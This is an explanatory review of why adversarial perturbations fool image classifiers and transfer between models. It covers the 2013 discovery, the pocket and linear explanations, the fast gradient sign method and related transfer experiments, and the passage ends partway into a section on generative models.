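# Why adversarial perturbations transfer between models, and whether they leave the manifold of natural images

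## What adversarial examples are and how their transfer was discovered

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, but a person would still classify it as before. Most of the research concerns photographs. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, for example, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) alter a picture of a pig with a pattern too faint for the eye to notice, and a neural network then labels it an airliner. Other networks often misclassify the same altered picture, even if they have a different design and were trained on different images. Researchers call this transfer. It is odd because one would expect a mistake that came from an accident in one network's training to be limited to that network.

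Since 2013 researchers have proposed several explanations. They disagree about the shape of the functions that networks learn and about where the altered images lie relative to natural ones, so understanding the dispute requires some geometry.

### Images, classifiers and boundaries

A computer stores a colour image as three whole numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, flatten these numbers into one long list before a simple classifier processes them, so a picture 32 pixels square becomes a list of 3,072 values. The list gives the image's position as a single point in a space with 3,072 axes, one per value. Brightening one pixel moves the point a short way along a few of those axes.

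A classifier takes a point, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. This divides the space into regions separated by the decision boundary, where the output switches from one class to another.

Training relies on a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight in the model, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and the training algorithm keeps adjusting the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker runs the same machinery with the roles exchanged: the weights stay fixed, and the gradient now lists how fast the loss would rise with each pixel value. In the notation of the lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues, the attacker looks for

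max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights, δ the perturbation (the change added to the image) and Δ the set of perturbations that count as small.

Two measures of a perturbation's size are in common use. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Two perturbations can have similar L2 norms but very different max norms. For example, a colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, which we can rescale to run from 0 to 1. Raising every value by one brightness step (1/255) gives a max norm of 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 1.5. Turning one black pixel white gives a similar L2 norm, about 1.7, but a max norm of 1, the largest possible. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest size the attacker may use under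 the norm the experimenter has chosen.

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, make the definition exact by adding a second classifier, the "ground truth", which represents the labels a person would give. A point x′ is an adversarial example for x if it lies within the perturbation budget, the ground truth assigns x and x′ to the same class, and the model labels x correctly but x′ incorrectly. The second condition excludes changes that alter the true class, such as redrawing a 3 as a 7.

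An attack is targeted if it aims at one chosen wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. The simplest untargeted attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes one step, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss), so every pixel value moves by exactly ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. This works well only if the gradient at the starting image remains a good guide across the whole step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption. It takes many small steps of size α, computes a fresh gradient each time, and after every step returns the point to the allowed budget:

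xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Under the max norm, clipping moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε to the nearest value within ε of it. A targeted version takes steps that reduce the loss for the chosen class.

Experiments suggest that PGD comes close to finding the worst perturbation, though it isn't guaranteed to find it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow band without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

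In a transfer experiment, the attacker computes the perturbation on the source model and then tries it on the receiving model.

### The data manifold

Almost every point in image space is meaningless, and an image made of 150,528 random values looks like static. Natural images seem to occupy a thin, curved sheet within the space, which researchers call the data manifold. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu et al., 2021) repeats two arguments for this view. First, random pixels hardly ever form a meaningful image, so natural images must be highly concentrated. Second, each natural image is surrounded by similar natural images that can be reached through smooth changes, such as altering the contrast.

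Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension of image manifolds from the distances between neighbouring images. In a set of dimension d, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows like r to the power d, so they could estimate d from the rate of growth. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they obtained between 26 and 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours they used. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each, they obtained between 7 and 13. They checked the method on artificial images from a generator with ten adjustable inputs, and the estimates settled at around ten.

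These figures are probably too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that estimators of this type understate the true dimension, and that the error grows as the true dimension rises. But even if ImageNet had 430 dimensions, ten times the highest estimate, more than 99% of independent directions from any photograph would still lead off the manifold. Schulte and Rügamer also note that the manifold hypothesis is still disputed, and that there is evidence for a separate manifold for each class rather than a single one.

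A perturbation is on-manifold if the altered image stays within the data manifold and off-manifold if it leaves. Researchers disagree about which kind adversarial perturbations are, and the answer limits the possible explanations. Under Petersen and Zech's definition, a classifier that agreed with people on every natural image could still have adversarial examples, but only among images that do not occur naturally.

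### The discovery of 2013

An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for several observations. A tiny change in a well-chosen direction fools a network that withstands much larger random noise. The change also transfers to other networks. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) adds that the perturbations that fool deep networks look like random noise to people, with no trace of the class the network reports.

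The discovery came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a paper that the International Conference on Learning Representations later made runner-up for its first Test of Time award (ICLR (2024) credits it with helping to start the whole field of adversarial attack and defence). Szegedy and colleagues began from an assumption that many people working on computer vision shared: since an imperceptible change does not normally alter what a picture shows, a network that performs well on new pictures should also give stable outputs in the close neighbourhood of each one. To test it they looked for the nearest exception. Given an image x and a wrong class l, they set out to

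minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r in [0, 1]ᵐ

where f is the classifier, r the perturbation and m the number of pixel values. The last condition keeps the result a valid image. This is a targeted attack with no fixed budget; the size of the perturbation is the thing to minimise. Since an exact solution is generally out of reach for a neural network, they minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead, using a standard optimisation routine called L-BFGS. The constant c sets the price of a larger perturbation, and a search over c looks for the smallest change that still produces class l.

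The method worked on every image and every network they tried, including small MNIST networks, AlexNet (the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012) and a network with about a billion weights, trained on some ten million images from YouTube. In their best-known figure, AlexNet labels a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Across 64 such images, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale, less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

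"Distortion" here is the root mean square change per pixel value, or the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the square root of the number of values. For MNIST that square root is 28, so a distortion of 0.063 corresponds to an L2 norm of about 1.8. Perturbations averaging that size made one MNIST network misclassify every digit. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, left the digits hardly readable, but 51% of the outputs were still correct.

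Part of that gap has a geometric cause. As Tanay and Griffin point out, a random step in a high-dimensional space is unlikely to head toward a nearby boundary. Noise of standard deviation 1 on 784 values has a length of about 28, but it typically moves the image by only about 1 along any one direction chosen in advance. The adversarial perturbation moves the image the full 1.8 toward a boundary.

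To test transfer, Szegedy and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half, giving A two hidden layers of 100 units each and B two hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. They trained network C, which had the same design as A, on the second half. All three networks misclassified 2.0 to 2.1% of unaltered test images. The researchers then used each network in turn as the source model, first with perturbations of the minimum size and then with the same perturbations scaled up to a distortion of 0.1. The table gives the resulting error rates.

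| Perturbation | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, lengthened | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, lengthened | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, lengthened | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
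| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Perturbations of the minimum size transferred modestly. Those made for A raised the error of B to 26.2%, but that of C only to 5.9%, compared with 2.2 to 2.6% for noise of similar size. The minimum size is a harsh test of transfer because these perturbations are constructed to barely cross the source model's decision boundary, so a model whose boundary is slightly further out will still classify the image correctly. The lengthened perturbations gave stronger evidence of transfer, as those made for A produced 98% error on B and 43% on C, while noise of the same size produced less than 3%.

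The lengthened rows also separate the effects of training data and architecture. Perturbations transferred almost without loss between A and B, which differ in design but share their training images. Transfer fell to between 27 and 43% between A and C, which have the same design but no training images in common. In this experiment, shared training data mattered more than shared architecture. Memorised quirks of particular images cannot fully explain transfer, because a good part of it remained between A and C. The two halves of the training data did, however, come from the same collection of digits.

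A companion experiment used six MNIST models, three of them linear classifiers with no hidden layers. The linear classifiers also had adversarial examples, so a model does not need hidden layers to have them. Perturbations made for the most heavily regularised linear classifier (the one whose training penalised large weights most) gave error rates of 48.1% and 47% on two networks with hidden layers, while Gaussian noise of twice the size gave 5% and 4.3%. These perturbations were large, with a distortion of 0.14. Perturbations made for the least regularised linear classifier had a distortion of 0.062 and gave error rates of only 2% and 3.9%, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the source model from that of perturbation size.

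### Pockets of error

Szegedy and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The more technical is amplification. For each layer of AlexNet, they computed an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then sets negative results to zero, the matrix's largest singular value is such a bound, because setting negatives to zero never increases a distance. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Leaving aside the normalisation layers, multiplying these gives a bound of roughly 790,000 for the whole network. The bounds therefore don't rule out a tiny change at the input becoming an enormous one at the output.

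Large Lipschitz bounds allow for adversarial examples but do not explain them. As Szegedy and colleagues say, small bounds would guarantee stability, but large ones do not imply that adversarial examples exist. The calculation also has no bearing on transfer. In slides for a reading group, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2014) further objected that a Lipschitz constant is a global property of a function, whereas adversarial examples concern the close neighbourhood of particular images.

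The other idea became known as the pocket hypothesis. It tries to explain how a network that classifies about 98% of new images correctly can misclassify an input very close to nearly every one of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that these misclassified inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet are dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, so that one lies close to virtually any test image.

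Tanay and Griffin turned the analogy into a classifier that separates positive numbers from negative ones. It labels every irrational number correctly and every rational number wrongly. A test number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier's accuracy is perfect. But the classifier labels √2 positive and its decimal truncations, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on, negative, because they are rational. These truncations get arbitrarily close to √2. Every number likewise has adversarial examples arbitrarily close to it, and random testing won't reveal them.

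The hypothesis is compatible with the fact that a network computes a continuous function, so its errors must fill regions with some volume. Such regions can have a small total volume and still come close to every input. For example, if we put a small interval around each rational number and let the widths shrink fast enough, the total length of the intervals can be as small as we like, although some interval still comes arbitrarily close to every number. The hypothesis requires only that nearly every test image has a pocket within the perturbation budget, which is a weaker condition than literal density.

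Read this way, the pocket hypothesis reconciles high accuracy with errors everywhere, because accuracy is an average over the distribution of images and a set of negligible probability does not change that average. When a member of Shalizi's audience made this point, Shalizi agreed, but added "good luck proving that there is a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs". The hypothesis also fits the failure of random noise to fool models, since noise would miss the pockets, while an optimiser that follows the gradient finds them. In his slides, Shalizi suggests how training could leave room for the pockets. The training images are isolated points with large gaps between them, and rewarding correct labels at those points does little to constrain the function over very short distances in between.

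The hypothesis also suggests a remedy, which is to find the pockets and train on them. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on a small MNIST network by continually adding new adversarial examples to the training set. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay and about 1.3% for dropout, both common regularisation methods. But they saw the gain only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers, so it is weak support for a claim about pockets among images. The noise results also support the hypothesis less than they appear to. A random step mostly misses a single flat boundary close to the image, for the geometric reason above, so the failure of noise does not show that the misclassified regions are small.

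The pocket hypothesis leaves two things unexplained. Tanay and Griffin ask how training would produce a rule as strange as the one about rational numbers; Szegedy and colleagues had pointed only to the high non-linearity of deep networks. The more serious problem is transfer. Imagine a second classifier of positive and negative numbers that is wrong on every number of the form √2 plus a rational. These numbers are just as dense as the rationals and just as improbable, but none of them is rational, so the two classifiers never make the same mistake, though each has perfect accuracy. Small, precisely placed pockets therefore give no reason for two models to agree in their mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues later made this objection and added that different models often agree even on which wrong class to assign. They also traced a line through input space and found broad stretches of error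 where the hypothesis predicts fine pockets. Nor does the hypothesis explain why networks A and C, which shared no training images, would have pockets in the same places, yet perturbations computed on A raised the error of C to 43%.

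## The linear explanation: many small changes that add up

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, whose output changes in proportion to the input. This is almost the reverse of the pocket hypothesis, and earlier accounts had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. An image has thousands of pixel values, and tiny changes to each one can add up to a large change in the output if they all push it the same way. By 2016 Tanay and Griffin, who were proposing a rival explanation, called this the generally accepted one.

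### The sum over pixels

The argument starts from the limited precision of digital images. An 8-bit file discards brightness differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier therefore has no good reason to treat an image x differently from x + η if every element of the perturbation η is smaller than that precision. They measured perturbations by the max norm for the same reason.

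Consider a linear model with one weight per pixel value. Its score is w·x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight. The perturbation changes the score by w·η:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The attacker wants w·η to be as large as possible while no element of η exceeds ε in size. Each term of the sum involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can choose the elements one at a time. The best choice is +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative, and each term then equals ε times the size of the weight. Therefore

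η = ε · sign(w)

w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where n is the number of pixel values and m the average magnitude of a weight. (At this point the 2014 paper prints η = sign(w), but its result, εmn, requires the missing ε.) The max norm of the perturbation is ε however many pixels the image has, but the change in the score grows in proportion to n.

Suppose a colour image has 150,528 values, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.007. The shift is then 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. With the same ε and weights of the same size, the shift for a 784-pixel MNIST digit would be only 0.055.

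To see how much 10.5 matters, suppose the model is a logistic regression, which turns a score s into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 6.9 gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%. Subtracting 10.5 lowers the score to −3.6 and the probability to less than 3%.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If the attacker picks the sign of each change by tossing a coin, each term of the sum is +0.00007 or −0.00007 at random, and the terms mostly cancel. A sum of n random signs typically has a size of about √n, so the shift is about εm√n, or 0.027. Both perturbations change every pixel value by exactly 0.007, so they have the same L2 norm, but the aligned one has about 388 times the effect, a factor of √n for n = 150,528.

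In their textbook, Petersen and Zech work out the change needed to fool any given linear classifier. If the classifier outputs the sign of w·x, then moving every pixel value by

2|w·x| / ‖w‖₁

in the right direction turns the score into its exact negative. Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes, the same quantity as mn. In the example it is about 1,505, so a change of 0.0066 per pixel value turns a score of 5 into −5. Petersen and Zech add that for a weight vector drawn at random from those of length at most 1, ‖w‖₁ exceeds any fixed number with a probability that approaches 1 as the dimension grows. The change per pixel value is then small, provided the image itself has a moderate Euclidean length. Critics of the derivation object that the ordinary score may grow with the number of pixels too.

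Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography" (steganography is the hiding of a message inside an ordinary picture). A linear model responds only to the part of an image that lines up with its weights, so a faint pattern that lines up well can outweigh a much stronger one that does not, even if a person sees only the stronger one.

The linear explanation doesn't require hidden layers or overfitting, so it also explains why the three linear classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested had adversarial examples.

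### Why deep networks behave in a linear way

A deep network is not a linear function overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the linear explanation still applies because designers, to make training easier, choose components that behave linearly.

The plainest case is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. A network with one hidden layer of these units computes

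f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, uⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where uⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and offset of hidden unit j, and aⱼ is the weight of that unit in the output. For any particular image, some units are active and the rest output zero. As long as a change to the image leaves the same units active, the formula reduces to

f(x) = (Σ over active j of aⱼuⱼ) · x + constant

The bracket acts as a single weight vector, which is also the gradient of f at that image, so the derivation for linear models applies with this vector in place of w. The same holds for networks with more layers, though the effective weight vector is harder to write down.

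Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, describe a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) as an exponential number of linear models that share parameters. They saw this as an advantage because the gradient passes through active units without shrinking, so training works well even in the lower layers. Without unsupervised pre-training, their ReLU networks had lower test error than networks with an older type of unit, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), on all four image collections they tried. The ReLU networks' error was 1.43% on MNIST, compared with 1.57% for tanh, and 16.40% on NORB, a collection of pictures of toys on cluttered backgrounds, compared with 19.29%.

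Glorot and colleagues also note that a large enough change to the input switches some units on or off, which moves the network to another of its linear pieces, with different effective weights. Petersen and Zech turn this into a precise condition for a network with two classes and a single output score Φ(x), whose sign gives the class. If the network were linear everywhere, the Euclidean distance from x to the decision boundary would be |Φ(x)| / ‖∇Φ(x)‖₂, the size of the score divided by the length of its gradient. Their theorem guarantees an adversarial example just beyond this distance if x lies further than that from the edge of its linear piece and a person would see no change of class within that distance. The theorem does not determine how large the linear pieces of a trained network are, so that has to be measured experimentally.

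Most of the 2014 experiments used networks with maxout units, which Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues introduced in *Maxout Networks* (2013). A maxout unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs and outputs the largest. Goodfellow and colleagues note that such a unit is linear almost everywhere, since a small change in the input usually leaves the same sum largest. They designed it to work with dropout, a training method that switches off a random selection of units and inputs at each step, so that training in effect covers a huge number of smaller networks. At test time, the full network with its weights halved is used in place of the average of all of them. This is exact for a stack of linear layers but only approximate for curved units.

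Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues argue that dropout also encourages large linear regions around the training images. Each unit has to give roughly the same output whichever inputs are missing, and this is easier if dropping an input rarely changes which of the sums is largest. If they are right, the network is closest to linear where an attacker starts. They did not measure the size of these regions, but they found that the averaging shortcut was more accurate for maxout than for tanh units.

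Sigmoid and tanh units also have a nearly linear range, in the middle of their S-shaped response curve. The curve is flat at both ends, and learning stalls there. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0 but only about 0.01 at an input of 3. Practitioners therefore try to keep units near the middle. A course page from Willamette University recommends rescaling the inputs to a standard deviation of 1 and drawing each initial weight from a range of plus or minus 1/√k, where k is the number of connections into the unit. The unit's total input then has a variance of at most 1 when training begins. This only sets the starting point, but Goodfellow and colleagues hold that well-tuned sigmoid networks also operate mostly in the nearly linear range after that. They give the LSTM, a design for sequences such as text, as another example of a network intentionally made to behave linearly.

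They concluded that making a network easy to train is in tension with making it hard to fool. Linearity keeps the gradient informative over a long step, which helps both the training algorithm and an attacker. They hoped that better optimisation methods might one day train more non-linear models and so escape the trade-off.

### The fast gradient sign method

If networks are close to linear, an attacker should not need the costly search that Szegedy and colleagues ran for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss J with its linear approximation around the image x:

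J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

The first term on the right does not depend on η, so the attacker only has to maximise the second. That is the problem already solved for the linear model, with the gradient in place of the weights. The solution is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of the magnitudes of the gradient's elements. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, supplies everything the formula needs in one pass, whereas the L-BFGS search needed many passes for every image.

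For logistic regression, the method finds exactly the perturbation within the max-norm limit that raises the loss most, because the loss depends on the image only through the score and always falls as the score moves toward the correct side. If the label y is +1 or −1 and b is the offset, the margin y(w·x + b) measures how far the score lies on the correct side. The method reduces this margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so a correctly classified image stays correctly classified only if its margin is larger than ε‖w‖₁.

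Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits perturbed with ε = 0.25, so only about one digit in a hundred had a margin above a quarter of ‖w‖₁. The perturbation is the pattern of signs of the 784 weights, added for one class and subtracted for the other. A person would see no connection between this pattern and the difference between a 3 and a 7. The model has little capacity and fits the data well, so neither non-linearity nor excess parameters can explain its failure.

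The table gives their main results. Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two classes, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Model | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
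| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The year before, the maxout design had set a record on MNIST with an error of 0.94%, the lowest among methods that used neither the two-dimensional layout of the pixels nor unsupervised pre-training. But a single gradient step was enough to make a maxout network misclassify nine in ten digits with very high confidence.

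The budget on MNIST was large. Changing every pixel by 0.25 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 7, about four times that of the minimum perturbations Szegedy and colleagues had found. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should tolerate changes of this size because MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, and people read the altered digits easily. Size alone does not explain the errors, since slightly larger Gaussian noise had done little harm to Szegedy and colleagues' networks. On CIFAR-10, the budget was about a fifth of the pixel values' standard deviation, which was roughly 0.5 after preprocessing.

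The change needed can be far smaller for photographs. The paper's opening demonstration uses an ε of 0.007 on GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet. In GoogLeNet's input units, this matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and it changed the network's classification of the picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence for their explanation, and it does count in its favour. If the loss curved sharply between the original image and the edge of the budget, the gradient at the starting point would be a poor guide to where the errors are. But the test is fairly loose. An untargeted attack succeeds if the step ends anywhere outside the correct class, so the loss may bend considerably along the way as long as it keeps rising. The method also fails more often on large networks. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning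 in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that it causes an error rate of around 63 to 69% on ImageNet for any ε between 2 and 32 brightness steps. The error rate thus barely changes when the budget grows sixteenfold, whereas a linear model's error would keep climbing toward 100%.

Linearity also predicts that one perturbation should work on many images. In a linear model the best direction depends only on the weights, so the same pattern does the most damage to every image of a 3. In a deep network the gradient acts as the effective weights and varies from image to image, so the prediction holds only as far as the gradients stay similar. Goodfellow and colleagues still list it as a consequence of their view, because they hold that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point where it ends.

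### Long stretches of error

The pocket hypothesis and the linear explanation predict different results when an attacker keeps moving in the same direction past the first adversarial example. If errors sit in small pockets, the network should soon return to the correct answer, and then perhaps err again. A linear model has a single flat boundary, so it would keep giving the wrong answer after the attacker crosses it.

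Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a maxout network with an MNIST image of a 4. They computed the gradient-sign direction once and moved the image along that line in both directions, recording the score of each of the ten classes. The scores formed long, nearly straight segments with occasional bends. The network classified the image correctly only in a short interval around the original. Outside that interval, it gave the same wrong class over long unbroken stretches. The researchers concluded that almost any sufficiently large ε produces an error if the direction is right.

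The plot comes from one image and one network. Much of the line lies beyond any reasonable perturbation budget, where the inputs no longer look like digits but the network still classifies them confidently. The part near the original image is still evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets, because the network starts misclassifying there and continues to do so farther along the line.

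Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested directions other than the gradient. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three models: a logistic classifier and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, which came fourth in the 2013 ImageNet competition. They added random Gaussian noise to each adversarial image, a hundred times at each noise level, and recorded how often the image kept its wrong label. The noise variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the original perturbation.

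Tabacof and Valle had to add noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation to escape the adversarial regions completely, especially for OverFeat. This is good evidence against small closed pockets, because a random step longer than the width of such a pocket would leave it in virtually any direction and change the label. In the same test, the regions around the original, correctly classified images were much more stable. Tabacof and Valle describe the adversarial regions as relatively dense but less well-behaved than the correct ones. The outcomes also varied widely between images. For OverFeat, at a noise level matching the original perturbation, in almost every case either all hundred noisy copies of an image kept their label or all of them lost it.

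Later work suggests that not all adversarial regions are broad. *Multi-attacks* (2023) reports a single perturbation that made an ImageNet classifier assign more than a hundred images to wrong classes chosen arbitrarily for each one. This is possible only if each image has an enormous variety of differently classified points nearby. Suppose each image is surrounded by N distinct regions whose classes are effectively random. With C classes and k images, a given perturbation produces all the chosen classes with probability 1/Cᵏ, so the attacker needs N to be about Cᵏ. From this toy calculation, the paper estimates the number of regions around each image at roughly 10 to a power on the order of 100, and each region is apparently small.

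This result is still consistent with rejecting the pocket hypothesis, which held that errors occur in small regions surrounded by correct answers. A large region where the network is wrong can still be divided into many cells, each with its own wrong class. An attacker who wants a particular class has to reach a suitable cell, rather than just leave the correct region. The result makes it less likely that the long intervals with one stable wrong class, seen along one line in a ten-class network, are typical of all directions in networks with a thousand classes.

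### Why different models make the same mistake

To explain transfer, Goodfellow and colleagues first address why two models both make an error, and then why they often give the same wrong class.

Under the linear view, a perturbation raises a model's loss whenever it has a positive dot product with the gradient of that loss, and it causes an error if ε is also large enough. Many perturbations meet these conditions, so each model's region of error is broad. An image that one classifier gets wrong therefore has a fairly high chance of lying in another classifier's region of error too.

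A calculation with the earlier example shows how much similarity between the models this requires. Let the source model have weights w and the receiving model weights v, all of magnitude 0.01, and suppose that the signs agree on a share p of the pixel values. The perturbation ε · sign(w) then shifts the receiving model's score by

ε · v·sign(w) = 10.5 × (2p − 1)

If the signs agree on 90% of the values, the shift is 8.4. If they agree on only 60%, it is still 2.1, nearly eighty times the typical effect of random noise. Two models can therefore differ considerably and still share many adversarial examples. But if the weights are unrelated, the signs agree on about half the values, and the perturbation is no more effective than random noise. This happens even though each linear model misclassifies everything on the wrong side of its boundary, which is about as broad as a region of error can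 be. A broad region of error is therefore not enough for transfer, and the two models must also have learned something in common.

To explain transfer, Goodfellow and colleagues propose that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same training data. That classifier's weights are similar across different subsets of the data, because a learning algorithm that generalises finds similar regularities in any large sample. Similar weights lead to similar adversarial examples. A linear classifier has one set of weights per class, so a perturbation that raises the score of a particular wrong class in one model should raise the score of the same class in the others.

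This would explain why perturbations made for one of Szegedy and colleagues' networks also fooled another trained on entirely different images. The overview *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of the MNIST 3s and 7s. They learned similar weights, so they have similar adversarial examples.

To test the idea, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network on MNIST and gave them to two shallow models. One was a softmax classifier, which is linear apart from its final conversion of scores into probabilities. The other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored centre point. If models make the same mistakes because they share a linear component, the softmax classifier should match the maxout network's wrong answers more often than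 the RBF network does.

| Comparison | Softmax classifier | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the maxout network's wrong class, among all examples that fool the maxout network | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Gives the maxout network's wrong class, among examples that both models misclassify | 84.6% | 54.3% |

The first row depends both on how often the other model is fooled and on how often it then picks the same wrong class. Dividing the first row by the second shows that about 65% of the examples that fooled the maxout network also fooled the softmax classifier, compared with about 29% for the RBF network. The second row covers only the examples that fooled both models, and there the softmax classifier still agrees with the maxout network far more often than the RBF network does.

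The RBF network's score of 54.3% is still high for a model chosen as the non-linear contrast, since guessing at random among the nine wrong classes would give about 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network has a strong linear component, because it also matched the softmax classifier's class 53.6% of the time. A simpler possibility is that some digits look alike. A damaged 4 resembles a 9 more than a 0, so any reasonable classifier might confuse the same pairs. This experiment can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The gap of thirty percentage points between the two shallow models is stronger evidence for a shared linear component, but it comes from a single comparison on one simple image dataset.

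Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that some of the maxout network's errors, including some that other models share, need another explanation. They claim only that linear behaviour is probably a major reason why models share so many errors. Their results support this limited claim. About a third of the examples that fooled the maxout network did not fool the softmax classifier, and when both were wrong, they chose different classes about 15% of the time.

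Later measurements support the role of similar weights in transfer on small tasks. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compares the input gradients of source and receiving models that separate 8s from 9s in MNIST. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. When the two models' gradients were more similar, the perturbations made for them were also more similar and transferred better.

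On ImageNet the evidence is less favourable. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the gradients of different networks are almost at right angles for most images, although the networks' decision boundaries line up well in the planes it examines. The gradient result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the shared-weights account, but it does not refute it outright, because even a similarity close to zero can matter in so many dimensions. In the worked example, the factor 2p − 1 is the cosine similarity of the two weight vectors. A similarity of only 0.02 would give a shift of 0.21, about eight times that of random noise.

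Agreement on the wrong class is also much weaker on ImageNet. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) describes targeted transfer, in which the receiving model must output the class the attacker chose, as far less successful than untargeted transfer. If all networks closely resembled one linear classifier, a perturbation aimed at a class should raise that class's score in every network. The fast gradient sign method rarely reaches a chosen class even on the source model. When the 2016 study plotted the classes in a plane containing the gradient of one network, VGG-16, and a random direction, 97.9% of the labels did not appear. The 84.6% agreement on MNIST is therefore a poor guide to results with a thousand classes.

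Tramèr, Papernot, Goodfellow and colleagues later found, in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), that adversarial examples span a connected subspace of about 25 dimensions, and that different models share a significant part of it. This finding fits the idea of broad adversarial regions but allows the models to differ in many other directions.

### Generative models and ensembles

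Goodfellow and colleagues also tested two rival hypotheses. One is that classifiers are vulnerable because their usual training teaches them to tell classes apart but not what real images look like. If so, a generative model, which learns the distribution of the images themselves, might be confident only about real images and therefore resist adversarial examples.

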